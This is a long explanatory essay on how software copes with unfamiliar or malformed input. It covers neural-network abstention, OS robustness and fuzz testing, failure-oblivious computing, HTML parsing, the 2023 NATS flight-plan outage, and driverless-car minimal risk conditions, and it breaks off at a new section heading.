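A system can decline for lack of knowledge only if it can detect that an input is unlike its training data. An image classifier can apply a confidence threshold, such as the 90% rule, or measure how far an image is from the training images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers before choosing a label, and a detector can compare this list with the lists from the training images. It can then reject the image if even the closest lists are too far away.

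Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks are often less confident about strange inputs than about ordinary ones, as a confidence threshold requires. As inputs became less like the training data, a network's predictions drifted towards a constant output, close to the best prediction possible without the input. For a classifier with ten equally common labels, that prediction is 10% for each. The researchers found this pattern in eight datasets of images and text, with two kinds of network and three measures of training error.

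They traced the drift to the later layers. Familiar images produce strong signals there because the weights have adapted to them. An unfamiliar image matches the weights less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants determine most of the output. That output is roughly like one of ELIZA's stock replies, except that nobody designed it.

Kang and colleagues then used this drift to make networks abstain. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible response, which was 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the scoring rule with t = 0.8. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction of the reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for any label and 0 for abstaining. A network that drifts towards these values will therefore abstain on very unfamiliar input, without a separate detector.

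The drift is only a tendency. It does not occur reliably for adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues cannot fully explain when it occurs. It is also little help in predicting how a network will respond to inputs that are new but similar to the training data. For instance, the networks that memorised random labels became more confident on unseen photographs as training went on.

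In 2022 Fang and colleagues proved that out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned in general, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results. They call detection learnable if some training method, given only familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same method has to do this for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration.

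The simplest obstacle is overlap. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise dogs using only photographs of dogs, and some photographs of huskies are indistinguishable from photographs of wolves. The classifier should accept these ambiguous photographs if no wolves ever turn up, but reject them if nearly all future photographs are of wolves. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can learn from them which policy to use.

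Even without overlap, detection can be impossible to learn. Fang and colleagues proved that standard fully connected networks can learn it in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also found that detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They concluded that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

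*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxed Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability, which required one guarantee to cover all kinds of unfamiliar input at the same rate. Under the weaker definition, the number of examples needed may depend on the kind of input, and several of the impossible cases become possible. Others remain impossible, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

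*PhantomBench* (2026) asked language models about concepts that do not exist and found that their replies reliably indicated how they would handle real but rare concepts. Developers can therefore test a model for weakness on rare concepts by asking it about made-up names, which are easy to produce in any number.

However, a question's unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign that it lacks information. The question about the dog's prednisone resembles thousands of ordinary questions about doses, so a detector that measures distance from the training data probably wouldn't flag it. A system is more likely to detect the missing information if it tries to do the multiplication, because it has only one of the two numbers.

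## Operating systems, servers and browsers given malformed input

A program can send an operating system a request as incomplete as the dog owner's question. To fetch data from a file, for example, it calls `read` with three arguments: the file, the memory address where the data should go, and the number of bytes. If the second argument is a null pointer, an address that stands for "nowhere", the request has no right answer. Unlike the dog's owner, though, the programmer has a published standard, POSIX, which most versions of Unix largely follow. It specifies the functions a system should offer and many of the errors they should report. The best response to a bad argument is usually an error code, a number that identifies the problem so that the calling program can handle it.

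### Ballista

In the late 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool called Ballista to measure how often operating systems respond this way (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998, *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*). The 233 POSIX functions they examined accept only 20 types of data between them. The researchers chose awkward values for each type, 190 in all, and had the tool combine them into tests, so they didn't have to write separate ones for each function.

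The test values for whole numbers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the machine can hold. Those for memory addresses included the null pointer and the address of memory the program had already freed. One of the test files was open only for reading, and another no longer existed. `read` alone had 3,120 tests, because it combined 13 values for the file, 15 for the address and 16 for the length. The full set of about 92,700 tests took roughly three hours.

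Some of the values were ordinary, because one bad argument can hide the effect of another. On several systems, `write` returned normally whenever the length was zero, whatever the other arguments were. It crashed on a null pointer only when the length was valid.

Ballista checked only whether a function crashed or hung. A computer can run this check without being given the function's purpose or the correct result of any call.

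The researchers graded failures on a scale that Koopman, Sung and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, had introduced. Its five levels spell CRASH:

- **Catastrophic:** the whole operating system crashes, or the fault spreads to other programs.
- **Restart:** the program that made the call hangs, and someone has to kill it.
- **Abort:** the program that made the call stops abnormally.
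- **Silent:** the call returns no error code although it should, as when a system reports success in opening a file with no name.
- **Hindering:** the call returns the wrong error code, such as one for a bad memory address when only the file was wrong.

Kropp and colleagues tested ten systems. They calculated the percentage of failed tests for each function, then averaged these percentages so that functions with thousands of tests did not dominate the result.

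| System | Average failure rate | Functions with no failures | Functions that crashed the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 9.99% | 58% | 0 |
| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 11.89% | 51% | 1 |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 12.54% | 55% | 0 |
| Irix 6.2 | 12.62% | 58% | 1 |
| HP-UX B.10.20 | 13.05% | 49% | 1 |
| SunOS 5.5 | 14.55% | 55% | 0 |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 15.07% | 47% | 0 |
| NetBSD 1.3 | 16.39% | 46% | 0 |
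| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 20.28% | 44% | 0 |
| QNX 4.24 | 22.69% | 37% | 0 |

Nearly all the failures were aborts. The rates exclude catastrophic failures because a crash of the whole system tended to destroy the test record.

These percentages don't predict how often a program will crash in ordinary use, since ordinary programs rarely pass such arguments. They also don't show how many bugs there are, because one missing check for null pointers can cause hundreds of failed tests, and a programmer might fix them all with a single line.

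Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000), in *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, ran more than two million tests on six versions of Windows, and similar tests on Linux. Very simple programs could completely crash Windows 95, 98 and CE. None of the tests crashed Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux. Linux handled bad arguments to the operating system itself more gracefully than Windows NT and 2000 did, but NT and 2000 handled bad arguments to the C standard library better.

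### Failures that leave no trace

The table leaves out silent and hindering failures, which is a serious gap. Ballista could detect crashes and hangs automatically, but detecting these other failures would have required a specification of the correct response to each call. A system that did nothing and returned "success" for every call would therefore have had a failure rate of 0%.

Even someone who knows the standard can find this hard to judge. Suppose a program reserves 16 bytes of memory and has the system write 17 bytes there. The hardware usually protects memory in pages of several thousand bytes, so if the extra byte falls within the same page, the operating system can't detect the error. In their 1997 tests, Koopman and colleagues therefore counted a silent failure only when the address was 0 or −1, which no system should accept. They also excluded calls such as a `write` of zero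 bytes, where a system may reasonably ignore the other arguments.

Comparing systems exposes some of the remaining cases. If thirteen systems return an error for a certain call and two report success, those two have probably missed a fault. Using comparisons of this kind, Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, estimated how 15 systems responded to exceptional arguments:

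| Response | Share of tests, from the lowest system to the highest |
|---|---|
| An error code | 55% to 76% |
| Abnormal termination | 18% to 33% |
| No sign of an error | 6% to 19% |

Individual calls also crashed five of the systems completely. These shares are higher than the failure rates in the 1998 table partly because they leave out tests in which every argument was ordinary.

Like the comparison of twenty neural networks, this method misses any fault that all the systems share. It can also raise false alarms, because POSIX leaves the result of some calls undefined, so two systems may differ without either being wrong.

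### The argument for aborting

Some vendors did not regard aborts as failures. Koopman and colleagues report that support staff at QNX considered them bugs in the application. On this view, a program that passes a null pointer is already broken, and stopping it at once shows its programmer where the mistake is, whereas an error code is useful only if the program checks it. POSIX partly supports the vendors' view. It does not guarantee that a system will detect a bad address, and it allows the system to send a signal, which normally ends the program, instead of returning an error code.

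The argument works best for functions such as `longjmp`, which makes a program continue from a saved position. On Digital Unix, `longjmp` failed every test. POSIX does not require it to recover from a false position, and the program would have no obvious sensible place to continue.

The argument is weaker for most other functions, which could plausibly have returned an error code. AIX failed less than half as often as QNX, so many of the aborts were avoidable. The argument also doesn't justify a catastrophic failure, in which one program's mistake stops everybody else's programs, or a hang, which doesn't show the programmer where the mistake is.

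But the vendors were right that an abort is better than a silent failure. FTX, a system for computers that must stay available, had far fewer aborts than QNX in the 1997 tests, but Koopman and colleagues note that QNX did better on silent failures. A buyer who mainly fears undetected errors could therefore reasonably prefer QNX. Buyers who want error codes can add them by calling the system through a small "wrapper" function that checks for null pointers first.

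Whether stopping is safe depends on what else relies on the program. Kropp and colleagues mention the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 after its builders reused navigation software from Ariane 4. According to the official inquiry, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity grew too large for the 16 bits reserved for it. The software treated this as a fault and shut the navigation unit down. The backup unit ran the same software and had just failed in the same way. The rocket swerved and broke up about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off, so ignoring the error would have been harmless. Other safety-critical systems also use deliberate "fail-safe" shutdowns when they can't interpret an input, but a rocket in flight can't stop safely.

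### Random characters

In 1988, Barton Miller's students at the University of Wisconsin used a cruder test, which they called fuzz testing. They fed streams of random characters to standard Unix utilities, small programs that do things like sort text and compare files, to see which ones crashed or hung. A utility passed if it did anything else, even if it quietly exited or printed nonsense, so this test also misses silent failures.

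Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the original fuzz tests three decades later in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2020). The figures for 1995 come from *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (2006).

| Published | Programs tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unix utilities | 25% to 33% |
| 1995 | Utilities on commercial Unix systems | 15% to 43% |
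| 1995 | Utilities distributed with Linux | 9% |
| 2006 | macOS utilities | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux utilities | 12% (9 of 74) |
| 2020 | macOS utilities | 16% (12 of 76) |
| 2020 | FreeBSD utilities | 19% (15 of 78) |

Miller and colleagues conclude that reliability has at least not improved, but the apparent rise in failure rates since 1995 and 2006 may be largely due to changes in the tests. The earlier studies used inputs of at most 100 kilobytes, while the largest in 2020 were about a thousand times longer. Three of the nine Linux failures and four of the twelve macOS failures occurred only with inputs longer than 100 kilobytes. Without these failures, the rates would be 8% for Linux, slightly below the 1995 figure, and 11% for macOS. The selection of utilities also changed between studies.

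Some of the faults are very simple. The program `bison` hung on a file that contained a single carriage return. It detected the bad input and, to prepare an error message, searched for the end of the line. The file had none, so the search never stopped. In a fault dating from 1994, `checknr` stored opening marks in a list with room for 100 and never checked whether the list was full.

The file-transfer program `ftp` supports the QNX staff's point about error codes. When it read a line with an unmatched quotation mark, one of its functions correctly returned an error code. The code that called the function ignored the error, used a memory address that had never been set, and crashed.

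A safer programming language prevents some of these faults but not all. Miller and colleagues also tested 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. None crashed, but three hung. One of the three was still making progress, but its running time grew with the square of the line's length, and the researchers estimated that it would need 155 hours to process a line of 93 million characters.

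Input can also be too random to test much of a program. In 1995 the researchers sent random bytes to programs with windows and buttons, and most of the tests got no further than the code that reads incoming messages. Properly formed messages about random mouse clicks and key presses reached deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs. But on Windows NT, malformed messages caused more failures. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications* (Forrester and Miller, 2000) reports that random clicks and keystrokes that a user could have produced crashed or hung 45% of applications, while raw random messages crashed or hung all of them. A program's response to unseen valid inputs is therefore a poor guide to its response to invalid ones.

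A newer project also compares operating systems, but it measures agreement with the standard and not just crashes. The FOSDEM talk announcement *os-test* describes tests of 16 operating systems against POSIX. The tests produced so many failures that the developer found it virtually impossible to report each one to the system's makers, and instead published the results for them to use.

### Inventing a value and carrying on

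Ballista and fuzz testing count a crash as a failure. Developers can avoid crashes by repairing the faults that cause them or by making the program continue despite them. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004) tried the second approach in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, using a modified C compiler that adds a check to every use of memory. If the program tries to write outside the memory it reserved, the added code discards the data. If the program tries to read from outside that memory, the code returns a made-up value. In both cases, the program gets no sign of the error.

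The choice of invented values matters because a program may keep reading until it finds a particular one. Midnight Commander, a file manager, sometimes searches past the end of its memory for the character "/". If every invented value were 0, the search would never end. The compiler therefore supplies all the small whole numbers in turn, but returns 0 and 1 more often because programs read these most. Computers store "/" as the number 47, so if the order were 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 4 and so on, the search would end at the 138th invented value.

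The researchers tested five programs with known memory faults, each in an ordinary version, a version that stopped at the first memory error, and a failure-oblivious version.

| Program | Input that triggers the fault | What the failure-oblivious version did |
|---|---|---|
| Apache, a web server | An address that a rule splits into more than ten parts | Returned the right page |
| Sendmail, which delivers email | A specially constructed email address | Rejected the address as too long |
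| Pine, a mail reader | A sender's name with many special characters | Cut the name short in the list of messages, but showed it in full in the message |
| Mutt, a mail reader | A folder name that grows too much when converted | Reported that the folder did not exist |
| Midnight Commander | An archive with many links between files | Showed the links as broken |

The ordinary versions all crashed on these inputs, and attackers could apparently use the fault in Sendmail to run their own code. The failure-oblivious versions all handled later requests normally.

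Stopping at the first error often made a program unusable. Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to check for messages, so the strict version could not run at all. A blank line in the settings file disabled the strict version of Midnight Commander. A single message that triggered an error kept the strict version of Pine from starting, and restarting it did not help because the message was still in the mailbox. Apache coped better because it replaces worker processes that die, but under a stream of attacks the failure-oblivious version still served about 5.7 times as many legitimate requests as the strict one.

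Rinard reports in *Survival Techniques for Computer Programs* that the added checks usually slow a program by less than a factor of two, but in some cases by a factor of eight to twelve. Users of the interactive programs noticed no delay.

### How far an error spreads

Rinard and colleagues attribute the results to "short error propagation distances". A server reads a request, handles it, sends a reply and starts on the next one, so a made-up value may spoil one reply but has little effect on later requests. Apache had room to record ten parts of an address, and its rules could refer only to ten, so it would never have used the data it discarded. The result of the failed calculation on Ariane 5 was not needed either. In Sendmail, the lost data did matter, but the program's ordinary length check then rejected the address.

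A program that calculates averages has no such protection. Suppose it has ten temperature readings of 22 degrees and mistakenly reads an eleventh from beyond the end of the list. If the method supplies 0 for that reading, the average is 220/11 = 20 degrees. That looks plausible, but every later calculation that uses it will also be wrong. Rinard and colleagues therefore expect the method to suit numerical programs less well. They also advise against using it while a program is still in development, when a crash does little harm and someone is there to fix the fault.

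The main objection is that users may receive wrong output without knowing it. Mutt came closer to this than the table suggests. It reserved twice the length of the original folder name, but conversion can make a name up to 7/3 times as long. A 30-byte name could grow to 70 bytes, of which Mutt would keep 60. The mail server then replied, correctly, that it had no folder with the shortened name. But the folder the user wanted may well have existed, since unusual names can be valid. On the CRASH scale this would be a hindering failure. If another folder had the shortened name, Mutt would open that folder instead, which would be a silent failure.

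Rinard's later experiments with a related technique had results ranging from recovery to wrong answers. The technique limits how many items of a certain kind a program can keep, and overwrites the oldest with new ones. Rinard deliberately set the limit too low at three places in Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. In the first case, Squid detected that a stored page did not match its signature and fetched it again, which only delayed users. In the second, it gave empty replies to all queries from network administrators. In the third, it sometimes gave the administrators wrong values. Squid still served everyone else as before in all three cases.

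The failure-oblivious compiler can log memory errors so an administrator can find out about them later. However, Rinard and colleagues acknowledge that hiding errors is one of their goals, and that programmers have less reason to fix a fault that does no visible harm.

### One broken fragment, two standards

Web browsers face malformed input constantly, because people make mistakes when they write pages. A page consists of text with tags that mark where an element such as a paragraph begins and ends. Here `<p>` opens a paragraph, `<b>` bold text and `<i>` italics, and a slash marks the closing tag:

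```html
<p>Take <b>two <i>pills</b> daily</i> with water</p>
```

The writer closed the bold text before the italics inside it, so the two elements overlap instead of one containing the other.

In XML, a general format for structured documents, this is a fatal error. When the parser (the part of a program that reads the tags) reaches `</b>`, the last element opened is the italic one, so the closing tag doesn't match. Under the XML standard, the parser must then stop passing the document's content to the program in the normal way, though it may look for further errors to report. A browser that receives the fragment as XML shows an error message, sometimes with the text before the mistake.

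HTML, the usual format of web pages, has a standard that tells the parser what to do next for any sequence of characters whatever. At `</b>`, the parser notes an error, closes both the italics and the bold text, and remembers that nobody has closed the italics explicitly. When it reaches the word "daily", it opens a new italic element. It closes this at `</i>` and continues in plain text. The result is the same as if the author had written:

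```html
<p>Take <b>two <i>pills</i></b><i> daily</i> with water</p>
```

The reader sees "two" in bold, "pills" in bold italics and "daily" in italics, which is almost certainly what the writer wanted.

Block's table of conversations also had a response for every possible input, but it needed a row for each. The HTML parser covers every input with a fixed set of rules, so it can process a page of any length. Like the networks that classify images, it never has to return an error.

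A defined result is not always a sensible one, though. In this fragment, the writer has left out the quotation mark after the first web address:

```html
<a href="dose.html>Take two pills</a> or <a href="help.html">call us</a>
```

The parser treats everything up to the next quotation mark as part of the address. The page then shows only "call us", without the instruction to take two pills. Every browser that follows the standard produces the same wrong result, and none shows a warning. An XML parser would stop at the second `<`, because XML does not allow that character inside an address, and the error would be obvious.

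### Being liberal in what one accepts

HTML's tolerance follows a rule of internet engineering known as Postel's principle or the robustness principle. In a 1980 specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, Jon Postel advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". In a related 1981 specification, the advice was narrower: a program should not reject input for technical errors if the meaning is still clear. The principle helped programs by different authors work together when the specifications were new and had gaps.

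Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue against the robustness principle in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published in 2023. They accept that some readings of the principle are healthy, but object to programs that quietly tolerate faulty messages because of the long-term effects.

If one program sends dates in the wrong format and the receiving program guesses what they mean, the sender's programmer never learns of the mistake. Other programs begin to depend on the wrong format, and a new receiver written strictly from the specification later fails on real messages. Users blame the new program, so its author has to copy the guess. Eventually the specification no longer describes what programs have to do, and newcomers can find out only by studying existing programs.

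Beeminder, which makes a goal-tracking service, says that its interface for other people's programs ignored any setting it did not recognise. A programmer who misspelled a setting saw no error and found out only later that the setting had no effect. The company can't easily start rejecting unrecognised settings now, because it doesn't know which programs would stop working. If it had rejected them from the start, it could have relaxed the rule at any time.

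Tolerance can also be a security risk if two programs interpret the same malformed input differently. For example, a request to a web server may give two contradictory values for its length. If a filter in front of the server uses one and the server uses the other, the server can treat the end of an attacker's request as the beginning of the next user's.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend updating specifications as problems emerge and making programs respond to undefined input with a fatal error, so that somebody notices the fault. This advice assumes that the people responsible can update the software. It does not rule out HTML's approach, which is to define how browsers handle broken pages. Browser makers used to repair these pages in their own ways, so a page could look right in one browser and wrong in another. The present standard gives a single rule for each case, so browser makers who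 follow it no longer have to guess.

The advice to fail visibly also depends on who sees the error. A programmer who sends a malformed request and gets an error back can correct the request. When a browser refuses to show a broken page, the error message goes to a reader, who can't correct the page and may have no way to tell its author.

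## The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023 an error reached engineers who could act on it, but it did not identify the input that had caused it. NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over Britain, uses a program called FPRSA-R to prepare flight plans for its controllers. That morning one valid flight plan made the program stop processing all plans.

Airlines file flight plans with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which adds detail and forwards them to the countries on the route. FPRSA-R extracts the British part and converts it for the older system that supplies the controllers' screens. It uses rules to work out each route instead of looking the flight up in a stored list. It had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018.

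### Two places called DVL

The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. A flight plan describes a route mainly by waypoints, which are named positions with short codes. This route passed two waypoints with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, which are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. A panel appointed by Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), investigated the failure. Its *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code.

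The message to NATS contained the route twice, once in the airline's own text and once in Eurocontrol's longer list of waypoints. The airline's text included DVL for Devil's Lake but not for Deauville. For the flight across the Channel, it gave only the name of an airway and the waypoint at its far end, LGL. Eurocontrol's list also gave the waypoints in between, including SITET, ETRAT and Deauville.

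NATS (2023) described the program's search in a preliminary report a week later, and the panel added the names of the waypoints:

1. In Eurocontrol's list, the program found where the flight entered British airspace, at APSOV, and where it left, at SITET.
2. It searched the airline's text for APSOV and found it.
3. It searched the same text for SITET, starting from the end, and did not find it. Airlines don't have to name the exit point, so the program was designed to try the next waypoint along the route.
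4. That was ETRAT, which was not in the text either.
5. After ETRAT came DVL, meaning Deauville. The program found a DVL in the text, but it was Devil's Lake, which the aircraft was due to pass almost six hours before reaching Britain.

The program had now placed the flight's exit from British airspace before its entry. It could not extract a route between those two points, so it raised a critical exception, a last-resort error after which a program cannot continue, and disconnected itself.

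The right answer was LGL, the next waypoint after Deauville, which appeared in the airline's text after APSOV. A search that never went back past the entry point would have ignored Devil's Lake and found LGL. NATS had described the necessary logic in a guide for the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, but the supplier accidentally left it out of the code.

The omission mattered only in rare circumstances. NATS's final report lists six conditions that all had to hold. The route had to include two waypoints with the same code, both outside Britain and on opposite sides of it, with one of them near the exit point. The airline's text also had to include the earlier duplicate but not the later one or the exit point.

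A backup system took over at once. It had its own hardware, power supply and data feed but ran the same software, so when it received the same message, it made the same search and also stopped, much as the backup navigation unit on Ariane 5 had done. Both systems had stopped less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

### From 800 plans an hour to 60

The older system holds plans for the next four hours, so the controllers did not lose their information immediately. But aircraft change their routes, heights and times, so the stored plans were soon out of date unless staff typed in the changes. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 800 or so that the software handled at busy times.

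NATS therefore limited traffic before the four hours were up. It accepted 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00, though staff exempted some flights.

Engineers kept restarting the software, but it kept stopping. The system that delivered the messages held each one until FPRSA-R acknowledged it. FPRSA-R always stopped before acknowledging the message containing the plan that had caused the failure, so every new connection delivered that plan again. Staff had set up a queue to hold messages back, but it caught only new arrivals. They believed no data was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and looked for more complicated faults.

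The log recorded that the program had stopped but not which plan was responsible. It was a public holiday, and the specialist on call spent about an hour and a half driving to the site. NATS contacted the supplier only after four hours. Within 20 minutes the supplier had worked out how to isolate the flight-plan message, without yet knowing what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

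About 5,600 flights used British airspace that day, against a forecast of about 7,500. The panel reports that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, another 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure.

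### The case for stopping

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state in which it can do no harm, as a railway signal turns red when its circuit breaks. NATS defended the shutdown as fail-safe. Controllers use flight plans to identify aircraft and predict where they will go, so a false route could be dangerous. By stopping, the software kept false routes from reaching controllers. A silent failure would have been worse, and so would the failure-oblivious method of inventing values to keep a program running.

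This argument justifies withholding one plan but not the other 800 an hour. NATS conceded in its first report that it would "clearly" have been better for the software to identify and remove the message. Stopping also created a danger, because aircraft already over the Atlantic kept coming and the restrictions did not apply to departures from outside Europe. Without drastic limits on other traffic, controllers would have had to handle many flights with incomplete information.

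NATS told the CAA's panel that the software could not have set the plan aside, because the error had interrupted the checks that would have removed it from the queue and because the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The supplier added that the system must not lose any message, because airlines send amendments that overwrite parts of earlier messages. The panel discussed this with NATS at length and still concluded that the design should have included a way to quarantine such data.

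In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the original 2018 version of the software in a simulator and gave it the same plan. That version also lacked the rule against searching back past the entry point, but it had a separate check that detected when an exit came before an entry. It sent the plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing the others. The supplier had lost this check in 2021, when it rewrote that part of the code for a change in how aircraft cross the upper airspace managed from Scotland. NATS had not known that the check existed.

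NATS added the discovery to its final report as an appendix and said it did not change the conclusions. But the discovery weakens the first of NATS's two reasons, because earlier versions of the same product could do what NATS had described as impossible.

### Setting one plan aside

The supplier's concern about amendments and NATS's concern about wider faults both have fairly simple solutions. The following sketch is not NATS's code:

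```python
for message in incoming:
    if message.flight in set_aside:
        send_to_staff(message)
        continue
    try:
        route = extract_uk_route(message)
    except RouteError:
        set_aside.add(message.flight)
        send_to_staff(message)
        if failures_in_last_hour() > 40:
            stop_and_call_engineer()
    else:
        send_to_controllers(route)
```

If the program cannot extract a route, it passes the message to staff and records the flight. Any later amendment goes to the same staff, so no amendment is lost or applied to a missing plan. Each failure affects only one plan. If more than 40 plans fail within an hour, the program stops, because the fault is probably in the software. The figure of 40 is only an example, but the limit should be below the 60 plans an hour that staff can enter.

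This code catches only errors that `extract_uk_route` reports as a `RouteError`. Other faults could still stop the whole program, so engineers also try to contain faults from outside the program. They can handle each plan in a separate process, so that a crash loses only the work on that plan. They can also have the delivery system move a message to a separate queue, often called a dead-letter queue, after a set number of failed attempts. This works even if nobody knows why the message causes failures. NATS's delivery system had no such limit.

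With a limit of one attempt, the backup would never have received the plan. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the main system. Both the company and NATS pointed out that the backup was mainly meant for hardware or connection failures. It suited that purpose because a power supply failing in one room does not affect the one in another, but a software fault is present in both systems from the start.

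Another way to degrade gracefully is to fall back to a simpler service, as NATS did with stored plans and manual entry. British airspace stayed open, but the fallback had less than a tenth of the software's capacity. NATS calculated that manual entry at 80% of the software's capacity would require about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. The panel accepted that this was not justified. The same fallback is far more useful with quarantine, because 60 plans an hour is too few to replace the software but more than enough to handle the occasional plan it rejects.

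### Would a different program have failed too?

The backup might have coped if another team had written its software. NATS already uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that developing, integrating and checking a second program was expensive. Neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic service that used different backup software for flight plans.

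The benefit depends on how often two programs fail on the same input. If each fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities separately write programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

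Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of another program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced only about 130 such tests. Some parts of the problem were harder, such as the geometry of three points on a straight line, and several students made mistakes in the same places.

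The published counts also allow an estimate of how useful a second program would be as a backup. If two of the 27 programs are chosen at random, the second fails on about 2% of the inputs where the first fails. The figure would be about 0.05% if failures were independent, and 100% if the two programs were identical. A separately written backup would therefore have failed on these inputs some 40 times as often as independence implies, but it would still have worked on about 98% of them. The programmers were students working on a single problem, so the experiment is better evidence against assuming independence than for these percentages, which may not carry over to air traffic control.

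The 2018 and 2021 versions of FPRSA-R had the same gap in their search, so neither could extract the route to Paris. But if the backup had run the 2018 version, it would have passed the flight plan to staff and kept working, although it might not have handled the airspace change for which the supplier wrote the 2021 version.

### What 15 million plans could show

NATS and its supplier told the panel that nobody could reasonably have found the fault by testing, and cited the 15 million plans that the software had processed before this case arose. That record allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 15 million, or one in 5 million, at 95% confidence by the rule of three. The software had handled about 250,000 plans a month over five years, so a failure rate of one in 5 million would mean a shutdown every 20 months on average.

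Even that is generous, because the program that stopped dated from 2021 and had been in use for only 20 to 32 months. If traffic was steady, its record was consistent with a shutdown as often as every 7 to 11 months. NATS still counts all 15 million plans, because the earlier versions had never received a plan like this one either. That is reasonable for estimating how often such plans arrive, but the earlier years provide no evidence about faults that the rewrite introduced. Airlines also file much the same routes day after day, so the number of waypoint combinations tested is far smaller than the number of plans.

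Before the 2021 version went into service, it correctly processed more than 400,000 test plans or marked them for manual handling. Some of those plans had duplicate waypoints, but not in the arrangement that caused the failure. If the tests had been a random sample of real traffic, they would have ruled out shutdowns more frequent than about one every 16 days. More tests of the same kind would have been a slow way to find this fault. A tester who read the guide could have tested for it with a single plan that had a duplicate before the entry point. The panel questioned why neither company's checks had caught the missing rule.

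### Repairs

NATS quickly added filters to hold back any plan that met the six conditions. On the night of 18 September 2023 it installed a correction that stops the search from going back past the entry point. That correction deals with the known case, but quarantine would also deal with cases nobody has thought of. After the simulator test, the CAA said it would work with NATS to ensure that the software could keep running after errors that no one had specified.

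The panel made 34 recommendations, including reviews of how NATS checks its suppliers' software, where it uses different programs as backups, and how it schedules specialist engineers. According to the CAA's *Final Status Update on CAP3193 Recommendations* (2026), the organisations concerned have either completed each recommendation or made it part of their continuing work.

On 8 September 2026 NATS's flight data system failed again, and more than 2,000 flights were late, cancelled or diverted. NATS (2026) attributed the failure to a software fault unrelated to the one in 2023, so it is not evidence that the earlier correction failed. But after three years of repairs, a fault in one system could still disrupt a quarter of a day's flights.

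## Driverless cars in situations they do not recognise

A driverless car can't just return an error when its software can't handle a situation, because stopping is itself an action and sometimes a dangerous one. NATS's flight-plan software stopped without physically obstructing anything, but when a car's software stops working, a two-tonne object is still standing in the road or moving along it.

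### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that needs no driver on board must be able to reach this condition without human help if part of the system fails or if the car leaves its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions it is meant for.

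The definition does not specify how the car should stop. It may stop where it is, leave the lane first or drive back to its depot. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front sensor might stop immediately.

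A robotaxi usually has milder options to try before it gives up on the trip. Each fallback depends on something that may not hold:

| Fallback | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Drive more cautiously | The software still has a roughly correct picture of the road |
| Ask a remote human, often while standing still | Somebody is free to answer, and the connection works |
| Pull over | There is a free space, and nothing is in the way |
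| Stop in the lane | Other people can see the car and get past it |

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the last two went wrong. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a car in Austin stopped in the path of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. None of these stops involved a collision, so crash counts would not include them.

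### The San Francisco power cut

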